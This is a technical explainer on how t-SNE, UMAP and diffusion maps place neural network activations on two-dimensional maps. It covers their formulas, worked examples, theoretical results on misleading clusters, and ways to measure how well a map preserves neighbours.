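Dividing by the row sums also reduces the influence of crowded regions. At σ = 0.25, the separation of the two rings ranked seventh in kernel PCA, but it ranks first in a diffusion map because a walker on one ring almost never crosses to the other. False shortcuts often matter less too. On a broad sheet with thousands of points, every long shortest path can go through a single false connection, but a random walker rarely reaches it. This advantage disappears on a thin chain like the one with 100 activations, because a walker at the end has only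 two ways to go and one of them is the shortcut.

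## How do t-SNE and UMAP place activations on a map?

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) aims to keep each activation's nearest neighbours close on the map but lets long distances change, whereas Isomap and diffusion maps aim to preserve distances across the whole cloud of activations. t-SNE converts distances in the feature space and distances on the map into two sets of probabilities, then moves the points on the map until the two sets match as closely as possible. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) works similarly but uses a different loss.

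### Neighbour probabilities and perplexity

For every activation xᵢ, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, imagine picking one other activation at random as its neighbour, with nearby ones more likely. The probability of picking xⱼ is

p(j|i) = exp( −|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ² ) / Σₖ exp( −|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ² )

where k runs over all activations except i. This is a Gaussian kernel again, but each activation has its own width σᵢ. The user doesn't choose these widths directly. Instead, the user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm finds the width that gives each activation that perplexity. The definition is

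perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the choice in bits. If k neighbours each have probability 1/k and the rest have probability 0, then H = −k · (1/k) · log₂(1/k) = log₂ k, and the perplexity is exactly k. A perplexity of 30 therefore means that the choice is as uncertain as an equal choice among 30 neighbours, although the actual probabilities fall off gradually with distance.

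Suppose an activation has four neighbours, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and we want a perplexity of 3. The table gives the probabilities for several widths.

| Width σ | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.7 |
| 1.71 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 3.0 |
| 1.75 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 3.1 |
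| 2 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 3.3 |

A wider Gaussian always gives a higher perplexity, so the algorithm can find the right width by repeatedly halving a range that contains it. If the target perplexity is 3, a width of 1 gives a perplexity that is too low and a width of 2 gives one that is too high. The midpoint, 1.5, is still too narrow, and 1.75 is slightly too wide. Further halving leads to 1.71.

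If all four distances were ten times as long, the search would return 17.1 and the probabilities would be the same. Activations in crowded and sparse regions therefore have about the same effective number of neighbours. If the activations are almost equidistant, as pure noise would be, the search narrows the Gaussian until differences of about 1 per cent in distance determine which activations count as neighbours.

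The probabilities are not symmetric, because xⱼ may have closer neighbours than xᵢ. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of activations n:

pᵢⱼ = ( p(j|i) + p(i|j) ) / 2n

These values add up to 1 over all pairs, and the averaging gives every activation a total of more than 1/(2n). With one Gaussian width for the entire data set instead, an outlier's values would all be close to 0, and its place on the map would be arbitrary.

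### Why the map uses a heavy tail

On the map, let dᵢⱼ be the distance between points yᵢ and yⱼ. Their similarity is

qᵢⱼ = (1/Z) · 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²)

where Z is the sum of 1/(1 + d²) over all pairs, so the q values also add up to 1. The curve 1/(1 + d²) is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t". Its tail is much heavier than that of a Gaussian, meaning that it falls off far more slowly with distance.

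SNE, an older method by Hinton and Sam Roweis, used a Gaussian on the map as well, and its maps tended to crowd points together in the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. Suppose activations fill a ten-dimensional region evenly. Volume grows as the tenth power of the radius, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many activations within distance 2 of a given activation as within distance 1. On a flat map, area grows only as the square of the radius. If the activations within distance 1 fill a disc of radius 1, those within distance 2 need a disc of radius 32 at the same density.

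Many moderately distant activations therefore have to be placed much too far out on the map. With the Gaussian exp(−d²), a similarity one-thousandth of the maximum corresponds to a map distance of 2.6. A point at distance 32 has almost no similarity, so the algorithm pulls it back in. Each pull is weak, but there are so many that together they close the gaps between clusters. With the heavy-tailed curve, a similarity of one-thousandth corresponds to a distance of 31.6, so the point can stay where there is room for it.

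### The loss as attraction and repulsion

The loss measures how far the map's similarities are from the original ones. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log( pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ )

with the sum over all pairs. It treats the two kinds of error unequally. If p is 0.01 and q only 0.0001, so that the map separates two close neighbours, the pair adds 0.046 to the loss. With the two values swapped, the pair's own term is almost zero (−0.0005). The only cost of drawing two distant activations close together is that they use up similarity that other pairs could have had. The loss therefore favours keeping neighbours together over keeping strangers apart.

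Substituting the formula for q splits the loss into three parts:

C = constant + Σ pᵢⱼ log(1 + dᵢⱼ²) + log Z

The middle term gets smaller when neighbours move together, while log Z gets smaller when points spread out. Differentiating both with respect to yᵢ gives the gradient

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + dᵢⱼ²)

The algorithm moves every point slightly against its gradient at each step, typically for several hundred steps. Two points attract each other if p is larger than q and repel each other if q is larger. For a pair with p = 0.092, q = 0.05 and a map distance of 2, the attraction is 4 × 0.042 × 2/5 = 0.067. If other points moved so that q rose above 0.092, the pair would repel each other.

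The gradient of t-SNE includes a factor of 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between two points on the map, and the gradient of SNE does not. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, point to this factor as the main difference between the two methods. At a map distance of 32, it makes the attraction between two points about 1,000 times weaker than it would be without the factor.

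### Early exaggeration

The first steps matter because clusters that form in the wrong places can later block each other from moving to better ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton therefore multiplied all the p values by 4 during the first 50 steps. The q values still add up to 1, so they cannot match the inflated p values, and attraction dominates. Neighbours gather into tight clumps, leaving enough empty space for whole clumps to move past each other. After step 50, the p values return to normal and the clumps expand.

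Modern t-SNE implementations use an early exaggeration factor of 12 for 250 steps. Bandeira and colleagues describe results showing that this phase behaves like spectral clustering, which groups points by the leading eigenvectors of a neighbour graph. A diffusion map arranges points in a similar way.

### What UMAP does differently

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but the calculation comes down to building a weighted graph and drawing it. The user sets the number of neighbours k (15 by default). Let ρᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour. The weight of the link from xᵢ to a neighbour xⱼ at distance D is

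exp( −(D − ρᵢ) / σᵢ )

and σᵢ takes the value that makes the k weights add up to log₂ k. For the four neighbours in the example, log₂ 4 = 2, which gives σ = 1.64 and weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, so every activation has at least one full-strength link, however isolated it is.

The two directions again have different weights, a and b, and UMAP combines them as a + b − ab. This is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists. Weights of 0.54 and 0.30 combine to 0.68, whereas t-SNE would average them.

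On the map, the similarity is w = 1/(1 + αd^(2β)), where α and β are constants that depend on a setting for how tightly points may pack. The default values are about 1.6 and 0.9, so the curve is close to that of t-SNE. But UMAP doesn't divide by a total. It treats each link as a separate yes-or-no question and uses the cross-entropy loss

Σ [ v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log( (1 − v)/(1 − w) ) ]

where v is the combined weight of a pair in the graph. The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart.

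Calculating the second term for all pairs would be slow, so UMAP samples pairs instead. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it also picks a few other points at random (five by default) and pushes one of the linked points away from them. This is called negative sampling, and it is one reason UMAP runs fast on large data sets. The original t-SNE compares all pairs at every step, which makes it impractical for many more than 10,000 activations. Newer implementations approximate the repulsion and can handle far more.

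### Why the two kinds of map look different

UMAP usually produces smaller, denser clusters than t-SNE, with more white space between them. Böhm, Berens and Kobak looked for the cause in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) by removing the differences between the methods one at a time. They replaced the calculated weights with equal weights on the links from each point to its 15 nearest neighbours. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each method produced nearly the same map as before. Setting α and β to 1 in UMAP did not change its map much either.

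The balance between attraction and repulsion does affect the map. t-SNE normally uses an exaggeration factor, which strengthens attraction, only in the early phase. If it keeps the factor for the entire run, the map changes in a regular way as the factor increases. At a factor of 1, the ten digits form separate clusters that nearly touch. At 4, the clusters shrink and digits of similar shape (4, 7 and 9, or 3, 5 and 8) move into groups, much like in UMAP's map. At 30, all the clusters join up. Strong attraction suits continuous shapes, while strong repulsion suits separate clusters and keeps more of each point's true neighbours.

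The extra attraction in UMAP comes from negative sampling. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022) report in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* that UMAP applies only about m/n of the repulsion in its stated loss, because it picks only m of the n points to push away. With five samples and 70,000 images, it applies about 1/14,000 of that repulsion.

Damrich and colleagues also worked out how this relates to t-SNE. Both methods can be seen as fitting a model of which pairs are neighbours. In t-SNE, the similarities 1/(1 + d²) add up to Z, which depends on the map and is typically 50 to 100 times n. Negative sampling in effect fixes this total in advance at the number of pairs divided by m. For 70,000 images and m = 5, this is about 490 million, roughly a hundred times the t-SNE total. The similarities can approach such a total only if neighbours move much closer together. By varying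 the fixed total in a version of t-SNE with negative sampling, the researchers could move smoothly from maps like those of t-SNE to maps like UMAP's.

The theory assumes that the map can reproduce the neighbour probabilities exactly. Damrich and colleagues acknowledge that no flat map of real data can do this. But the experimental results match the theory, and they are evidence against attributing UMAP's compact clusters to its topological derivation. The amount of white space on a UMAP map depends partly on how many random points the program pushes away at each step.

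### Where the points start

McInnes and colleagues wrote that UMAP arguably preserves more of the global structure than t-SNE, and a later comparison on biological data seemed to confirm this. Kobak and Linderman, in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, traced the apparent advantage to the points' starting positions. The t-SNE programs in that comparison placed the points at random, while UMAP started from a rough map made with the eigenvectors of its neighbour graph. Kobak and Linderman found that the two methods did equally well when given the same kind of start, and that both did worse with random starts than with informative ones.

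We can see from the formulas why the initial positions have so much influence. Suppose the activations form four well-separated clusters in a row, A, B, C and D. Nearly all the neighbour probabilities between clusters are zero, even for adjacent clusters such as A and B, so the loss contains almost no information about the order of the row. The clusters are therefore likely to keep whatever arrangement they have when they form on the map.

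The usual remedy is to start from the first two principal components, scaled down to a tiny size so that the points can still rearrange. The broad layout of the finished map then partly reflects PCA and its limitations. For example, two clusters that differ only in a low-variance direction may start on top of each other.

### From a network to a map

A researcher chooses a layer of the network and a set of inputs, and saves one activation for each input. For a language model, this might be the activation at the last token of every prompt. The researcher then usually applies PCA, which makes the distances faster to compute and removes some noise. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 components, while *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) kept 50. The map cannot show anything that lies outside these components. Finally, the researcher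 runs t-SNE on the reduced activations, with a perplexity of 30 in most programs, and colours the points by label.

The labels don't affect where the points go, so if the colours form separate patches, the activations must contain information related to the labels. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested for this kind of separation numerically. They mapped 6,000 handwritten digits, using a variant of t-SNE that also drew on the other 54,000 images in the collection, and classified each digit by its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.13 per cent on the map and 5.75 per cent with the original 784 pixels, so reducing the images to two dimensions did not make nearest neighbours less useful for telling digits apart.

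Maps can show curves as well as clusters. t-SNE mapped 1,440 photographs of 20 objects, each turned through a full circle in 72 steps, and placed the photographs of many objects in closed loops. If an object looked similar from the front and the back, its loop bent to bring those views close together. The photographs of four toy cars instead formed four parallel strips, aligned by the direction the cars faced.

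The rows of the matrix can also represent things other than activations. In the 2026 t-SNE maps, for example, each point represents a whole language model. A researcher can also map the features of a sparse autoencoder by using each direction in its dictionary as a row. If all the directions have length 1, neighbours on the map are features that point in similar directions, though they are not necessarily active in the same texts.

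Standard t-SNE is limited for comparing data sets because it has no formula that turns an activation into a position. Adding points means running it again, which can move all the others. With PCA, new activations can go straight onto an existing plot because the directions are fixed.

### Changing the perplexity and the seed

Low perplexities emphasize local structure and high ones better preserve the global layout, according to *Preserving global structure*, a documentation page for openTSNE, a Python version of t-SNE. What counts as low depends on the size of the groups in the data. The night-sky data have 25 phrasings for each object. Suppose the 25 activations for Sirius formed a tight cluster. Each would have 24 others close by, so a perplexity of 5 could be met within the cluster, and nothing would tie Sirius to other stars. Because 24 neighbours allow a perplexity of at most 24, a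 perplexity of 30 would require the Gaussians to widen until they took in activations for other objects. The map would then begin to show which objects have activations near those for Sirius.

UMAP's number of neighbours has a similar effect. McInnes and colleagues tested it on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, which have no real structure. With few neighbours, UMAP made random variation in the sample look like fine structure.

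The random seed determines the points' starting positions if these are random and, in UMAP, also which points push each other away. The loss has many local minima, so t-SNE runs from different random starts can give different maps. Some differences are harmless, since rotating or reflecting a map doesn't change the distances between points. But Hoyt and Owen warn that the seed may strongly affect where a well-separated cluster is placed, while the relative position of clusters that touch or overlap is probably more stable. Starting from PCA makes runs easier to reproduce but doesn't guarantee a good layout.

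In an example from openTSNE, default t-SNE put points of the same colour at both the top and the bottom of the map. Using PCA to set the starting positions brought them closer together, and then also measuring distance by angle improved the map further.

### Following images through a network

Hoyt and Owen used these maps to see how image classifiers rearrange their inputs from layer to layer. One of their networks was a ResNet50 trained first on a large photo collection and then on sorting small greyscale pictures of clothing into ten classes. They recorded its activations for test images at 16 points between layers 17 and 173. To make the maps comparable, they reduced each layer's activations to 50 principal components and used the same random seed for every map.

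Trousers already formed a separate cluster at layer 17. Sandals split off from the other footwear by layer 69, and trainers separated from ankle boots by layer 101. T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts remained mixed until almost the end. These are the classes that the finished network confuses most, and it classified only 768 of 1,000 shirts correctly.

By contrast, bags formed two widely separated clusters up to layer 49. Hoyt and Owen looked at the pictures and found that one cluster had handles standing well clear of the bag, while the other consisted of clutches and satchels with no strap or a strap close to the bag. The two clusters touched by about layer 91 and had apparently merged by layer 163 or 173. The network had only one label for bags, so training did not reward keeping the two kinds apart. It still recognized 983 of 1,000 bags.

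t-SNE pointed to a distinction between the two kinds of bag that nobody had labelled in advance. The network may have discarded this distinction in the later layers, or it may have kept it in a direction with too little variance to affect the neighbours or to survive the reduction to 50 components. Training a classifier to tell the two kinds of bag apart at layer 173 could show which happened. Repeating the maps with several seeds and perplexities would also show how much the merger depends on the settings.

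The second network shows why missing clusters should be interpreted with caution. It learned from scratch to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. The classes were thoroughly mixed on the maps of layers 14 and 18, and groups began to appear at layer 30 but still overlapped a lot. Yet when Hoyt and Owen trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations, its accuracy on test images hardly improved after layer 30. The classifier therefore had access to most of the information needed to tell the classes apart well before t-SNE showed clean clusters.

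Cats and dogs stayed connected through layer 56 and separated only at layer 60, the network's output. Even there, some cats lay at one end of the dog cluster. The network had misclassified these images with high confidence, so the gap between the clusters reflected the network's decisions.

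## What can be inferred from clusters in a t-SNE map, and how can the map be checked?

Two separate clusters on a t-SNE map are reliable evidence of two groups of activations only if clusters on the map imply clusters in the feature space. The first theorems about t-SNE prove the converse, that clear clusters in the data appear as clusters on the map.

### From clusters in the data to clusters on the map

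Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, analysed early exaggeration, the opening phase in which the algorithm multiplies all attraction by a factor A. They assume that activations in the same cluster have high enough neighbour probabilities, that A times the step size h is about a tenth of the number of activations n, and that all points start within a tiny square. Each cluster then shrinks exponentially fast on the map until its diameter is at most

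c · h · ( A · Σ pᵢⱼ + 1/n )

where c is a constant and the sum runs over the activations j outside i's cluster. The better the clusters are separated in the feature space, the smaller this sum is and the tighter the clumps become. The usual settings, a factor of 12 and a step size of 200, meet the assumptions up to roughly 20,000 activations.

Two shrinking clusters could still end up in the same place in the map. Linderman and Steinerberger thought this extremely unlikely but did not prove it. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) supplies a proof for data that meet two conditions. It shows that t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably makes every cluster visible, meaning that any two of its points are at most half as far from each other as from any point outside it. The first condition concerns distances within a cluster, where b is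 a typical squared distance. No squared distance may be below b/(1 + γ), and each activation must be within squared distance b of more than half of the others in its cluster. The second condition is that squared distances between clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n)·b.

The gap between clusters can be small. With 10,000 activations and γ = 0.01, squared distances between clusters need to exceed b by only 9 per cent. For bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, the distance between centres needs to grow only as d^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, while a typical activation lies about √d from its own centre. Arora and colleagues also considered two bell-shaped clouds with the same centre but different spreads. t-SNE can show most of the inner cloud as a cluster, so a cluster on the map need not have its own centre in the feature space.

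Both proofs let the exaggeration factor grow in proportion to n, but in practice it is a constant, as Li and Mossel (2026) point out in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*. Real data may also violate the proofs' conditions. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (Haridas and Murray, 2026) cites experiments in which real data with known clusters did not meet Arora and colleagues' condition, and t-SNE failed to show the clusters at any perplexity tried.

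### The same map from strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, asked whether a clustered map implies clustered data. They measured the strength of a clustering mainly by its silhouette score. For one activation, let a be its average distance to the others in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

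s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the whole data set is the average of s. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when other clusters are about as close as one's own.

Their main result follows from a short calculation. Let Dᵢⱼ be the squared distance between activations i and j, and add a constant C to every one of these. The neighbour probability becomes

exp(−(Dᵢⱼ + C)/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−(Dᵢₖ + C)/2σᵢ²)

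= exp(−C/2σᵢ²) · exp(−Dᵢⱼ/2σᵢ²) / [ exp(−C/2σᵢ²) · Σₖ exp(−Dᵢₖ/2σᵢ²) ]

= exp(−Dᵢⱼ/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−Dᵢₖ/2σᵢ²)

which is the old probability. Since this holds at every width σᵢ, the search for the right perplexity also ends at the same width. The loss depends on the data only through these probabilities, so it does not change either, and t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps as before.

If an activation has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4, and 2σ² = 3, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes both exponentials about 300 trillion times smaller but leaves their ratio, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. The farther neighbour goes from being twice as far away as the nearer one to being only 1.5 per cent farther (10.20 against 10.05).

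We can always construct data in which the squared distance between every two activations is larger by a positive constant C, by giving each activation its own new axis and moving it √(C/2) along that axis. Any two activations then differ by √(C/2) on each of two new axes, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

The table applies this to two clusters a distance of 1 apart, each made up of identical activations. The silhouette score falls almost to zero in the rows after the first.

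| Constant added (C) | Distance within a cluster | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.05 | 0.005 |

t-SNE can turn all four data sets into the same map, with two perfectly tight clusters. Bergam and colleagues proved the general version: for any data set with a positive silhouette score, there is another with a score as close to zero as one likes and exactly the same t-SNE maps at every perplexity. They built such an "impostor" for measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was practically indistinguishable from the original.

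Independent noise on thousands of axes adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so the last row of the table could describe two real groups obscured by noise. Because t-SNE ignores the constant, it can reveal such groups, a benefit that Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. However, the map does not show how large the difference between the groups is relative to the other variation in the data. In the last row, that difference accounts for only 0.5 per cent of the variance.

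Shrinking all distances by a common factor does not affect t-SNE either. One can therefore shrink any data set, then add a constant that brings every distance close to 1, without changing its map. Any map that t-SNE can produce could thus come from almost equidistant points, and two data sets whose distances differ by less than 1 per cent can have completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues obtained very different maps of 200 points from slightly different distances.

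They chose those distances deliberately, and random noise is unlikely to produce a particular map. But random points in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly equidistant, so the layout of a map of high-dimensional data can depend on differences just as small. Running PCA first breaks the exact equality because it removes part of the added variation. In Bergam and colleagues' tests, data with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

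### One added point, and points far away

A single extra point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the average of the data, the clusters disappeared from the map.

High-dimensional geometry explains this. If each axis has variance 1, two points in a cluster have a squared distance of about 4,000, but a point's squared distance from its cluster's centre is only about 2,000. The overall average is therefore closer to nearly every point than any other point is. At a perplexity of 30, the added point would receive about 55 per cent of an activation's neighbour probability if the activation's 399 other neighbours were all equally distant. The Gaussian can then stay wide, so the small differences in distance that separate the clusters barely affect the neighbour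 probabilities. At a perplexity of 1, all of every other point's neighbour probability goes to the added point. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in this case, a data set with a silhouette score of 0.42 and one with no clusters can have identical maps.

Researchers often put centroids on the same t-SNE map as the individual activations, which adds points of this kind. It would be safer to compute the map without the centroids and mark them afterwards.

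By contrast, t-SNE pulls outliers in toward the other points. Bergam and colleagues measured how far an outlier stands apart by dividing its distance from the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). On any finished t-SNE map of many points, this ratio is at most about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. Even a remote activation has a total neighbour probability of more than 1/(2n), where n is the number of points, and this probability creates an attraction to the rest. If the outlier were very far out on the map, the attraction would exceed the repulsion and draw it back.

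In practice, the ratio rarely went above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them in. The massive activations of language models would probably show the same contrast, since they dominate a PCA plot but might look ordinary on a t-SNE map.

Bergam and colleagues also used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to turn 2,225 BBC news articles into vectors of 1,024 numbers. The articles cover five topics, which form clusters on the t-SNE map. Adding 220 points (about 10 per cent) near the middle of the data could halve the map's silhouette score for the topics, even though the score was calculated from the original articles only. Adding 1,100 distant outliers (about 50 per cent) did not weaken the clusters.

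PCA showed the opposite pattern in the same experiments, because distant outliers can determine the directions of greatest variance and a point at the average barely affects them. UMAP behaved more like t-SNE. It gave similar maps for the blood cells and their impostor, though with the clusters in different positions, and it was just as unstable for nearly equidistant points. Adding one central point distorted the map less than in t-SNE, but adding several could change the clusters' shapes considerably. UMAP also hid outliers, often placing them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge.

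UMAP's formula suggests why the impostor's map is similar but not identical. The weights depend on each distance minus the distance to the nearest neighbour, so a constant added to every distance would cancel, but one added to every squared distance does not cancel exactly. There is little theory to take this explanation further, because UMAP has no theorems comparable to those for t-SNE, as Verma notes in *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*.

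### What t-SNE does when there are no clusters

Li and Mossel proved that when more than three activations are all equidistant, the two-dimensional t-SNE map with the lowest loss places them all at a single point. Equidistant activations have equal neighbour probabilities for all pairs, so the loss reaches its minimum of zero only if all similarities on the map are equal too. This requires all map distances to be equal, which is possible for more than three points in a plane only if they coincide.

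They also proved that, for large random samples from a high-dimensional sphere, the best map puts nearly all the points in a tiny disc. The proof assumes one fixed Gaussian width for every activation, whereas t-SNE normally adapts the widths to the data.

The result seems to contradict Arora and colleagues. If one removes a thin band around the sphere's equator, the two remaining caps should be far enough apart for t-SNE to separate them, yet the best map still squeezes everything into a tiny disc. Both results may hold, with the caps forming two clusters inside the disc. Alternatively, early exaggeration may separate the caps and later steps undo this, or the algorithm may stop at a good local minimum that differs from the best map. Li and Mossel's experiments mainly support the first explanation, two clusters inside a small disc. A plotting program would enlarge that disc to fill the page,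 so viewers could not tell how small it was unless the axes were numbered.

Haridas and Murray studied data with perfect rotational symmetry, such as an evenly filled ball, which has no natural place for a boundary. They constructed infinitely many maps on which the gradient of the t-SNE loss is zero. Many of these show false clusters or tear apart regions that are connected in the data. The proof relies on two conjectures, and a zero gradient doesn't guarantee that a t-SNE run would stop at that map. Still, the result fits what users see when they change the random seed.

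Calder and colleagues found the same tendency in a simplified version of the problem, with very many points on a line and a one-dimensional map. Exactly one smooth map is optimal, but infinitely many maps with breaks are equally good. Linderman and Steinerberger had earlier seen something similar when they ran t-SNE with default settings on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The random start tangled the line so badly that the algorithm could not straighten it. A gap in a curve on a t-SNE map is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the activations.

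### Can any flat map keep all the neighbours?

Other algorithms have their own limit. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) represents data as a graph that links each activation to its neighbours. In a good map, linked points should be closer than a single threshold r, and unlinked points should be at least α·r apart. With α = 1, a viewer could recover every link from the map.

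This can be impossible when the data contains a hub. Suppose one activation is a neighbour of six others, none of which are neighbours of each other. On the map, all six must be within r of the hub but at least r from one another. In a triangle formed by the hub and two of them, the side opposite the hub is the longest, so the angle at the hub is more than 60 degrees. Six neighbours would need six such angles around the hub, but only five fit. High-dimensional data can have hubs with hundreds of mutually distant neighbours, such as the point added at the average in the experiment with 400 points.

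Snoeck and colleagues proved that, for almost all graphs, the number of dimensions needed grows at least with the logarithm of the number of points, n. In Euclidean space with α = 1, it is at least n/15 − 1/4, or about 666 dimensions for 10,000 points. Even when the graph has clear clusters, the number needed generally still grows with n, so a map can show the right clusters and still get the neighbours inside them wrong.

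But "almost all" counts every possible graph equally, and in a typical one each point is linked to about half of the others. Neighbour graphs of real activations are much sparser, and some sparse graphs, such as a ring or a chain, fit on a flat map. The logarithm also grows slowly, so for 10,000 points and α = 1, the explicit bound that covers all kinds of space is only 1.9 dimensions. The theorem rules out a method that works for every input, but it does not show how bad the map of a given network is.

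### The dispute over t-SNE and UMAP

Biologists have argued most fiercely about this question because they routinely use these maps to display the gene activity of thousands of cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, recommend giving up the practice. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data. The Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of cells in at least one of the lists, averaged more than 0.7. This corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

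The maps also distorted larger structures. When Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from each other, the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data. In groups of nearly equidistant cells, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance was 4 to 200 times as high on the maps as in the original data. In another test, two methods of merging data sets mixed the cells about equally well, but on the UMAP maps one result looked well mixed and the other unmixed. A researcher comparing the activations of two networks on one map could likewise misjudge how well they mix.

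Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances, the elephant scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but objected that t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve distances.

They also measured neighbourhoods, using each cell's 10 nearest neighbours. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's neighbours predicted its type with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with less than 62 per cent for two-dimensional PCA and the elephant. The t-SNE and UMAP maps kept over 15 per cent of the original neighbours, compared with less than 5 per cent for PCA and the elephant. Fifteen per cent is far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance for 10,000 cells. Still, every method kept less than 40 per cent, so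 a map can replace most of a cell's exact neighbours with other cells of the same type.

Most of these measures depend on cell types that earlier researchers had found by clustering, which might favour maps that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion. Their silhouette scores are less persuasive. They were much higher on the maps than in the original data, which Lause and colleagues took as a sign that high-dimensional distances are unreliable. But Bergam and colleagues' theorem implies that t-SNE can raise the score to any level when the real differences are slight, so a high score on the map is weak evidence about the data.

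Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and shouldn't be used for further calculations. They disagree about using them to explore data. Chari and Pachter consider this counterproductive, while Lause and colleagues recommend it, provided that any finding is tested in the original data.

de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, take the second view. Their review has 21 authors, including Kobak and UMAP's co-inventor Leland McInnes, so it is not a neutral verdict. They compare a map to a microscope, which can reveal things nobody was looking for but does not test hypotheses. Across four data sets, t-SNE preserved local structure best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling preserved global structure best.

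In an example close to the study of networks, they used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two principal components captured less than 7 per cent of the variance and gave a fuzzy cloud. t-SNE and UMAP showed clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics, and t-SNE also separated individual countries. On data from cells developing continuously over time, however, both methods emphasized separate clusters and hid the continuous path. Which method misleads more depends on whether the data form groups or a continuum, which is often what the researcher wants to find out.

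### Measuring the quality of a map

Several scores compare a map with the original activations. Jarkko Venna and Samuel Kaski proposed a pair of them that distinguish two kinds of error. A false neighbour is among the k nearest points on the map but not in the feature space, and a missing neighbour is the reverse. Trustworthiness penalizes false neighbours:

T(k) = 1 − [ 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1)) ] · Σ (rᵢⱼ − k)

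The sum runs over every point i and each of its false neighbours j, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank among i's neighbours in the feature space. A false neighbour that is really the 500th nearest therefore lowers the score more than one that just missed the list. Continuity applies the same formula to missing neighbours, using their ranks on the map. Both scores are 1 if the map has no false or missing neighbours.

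The share of neighbours kept is simpler. If Nᵢ and Mᵢ are the sets of i's k nearest neighbours in the feature space and on the map, it is

(1/nk) · Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ|

Random placement would give k/(n − 1). To check the global layout, one can rank all pairs of points by their distance in the feature space and again by their distance on the map, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

For example, suppose six activations, numbered 1 to 6, are evenly spaced around a ring, and a map cuts the ring between 6 and 1 and lays the points out in a straight line. With k = 2, the neighbours of point 1 are points 2 and 6 in the feature space but points 2 and 3 on the map. The false neighbour, point 3, has rank 3 in the feature space (tied with point 5), and the missing neighbour, point 6, has rank 5 on the map. Point 6 has the mirror-image errors, and the other four points have none. The factor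 in front of the sum is 2/60.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 1 − (1 + 1)/30 | 0.93 |
| Continuity | 1 − (3 + 3)/30 | 0.80 |
| Share of neighbours kept | 10/12 | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation of distances | over all 15 pairs | 0.59 |

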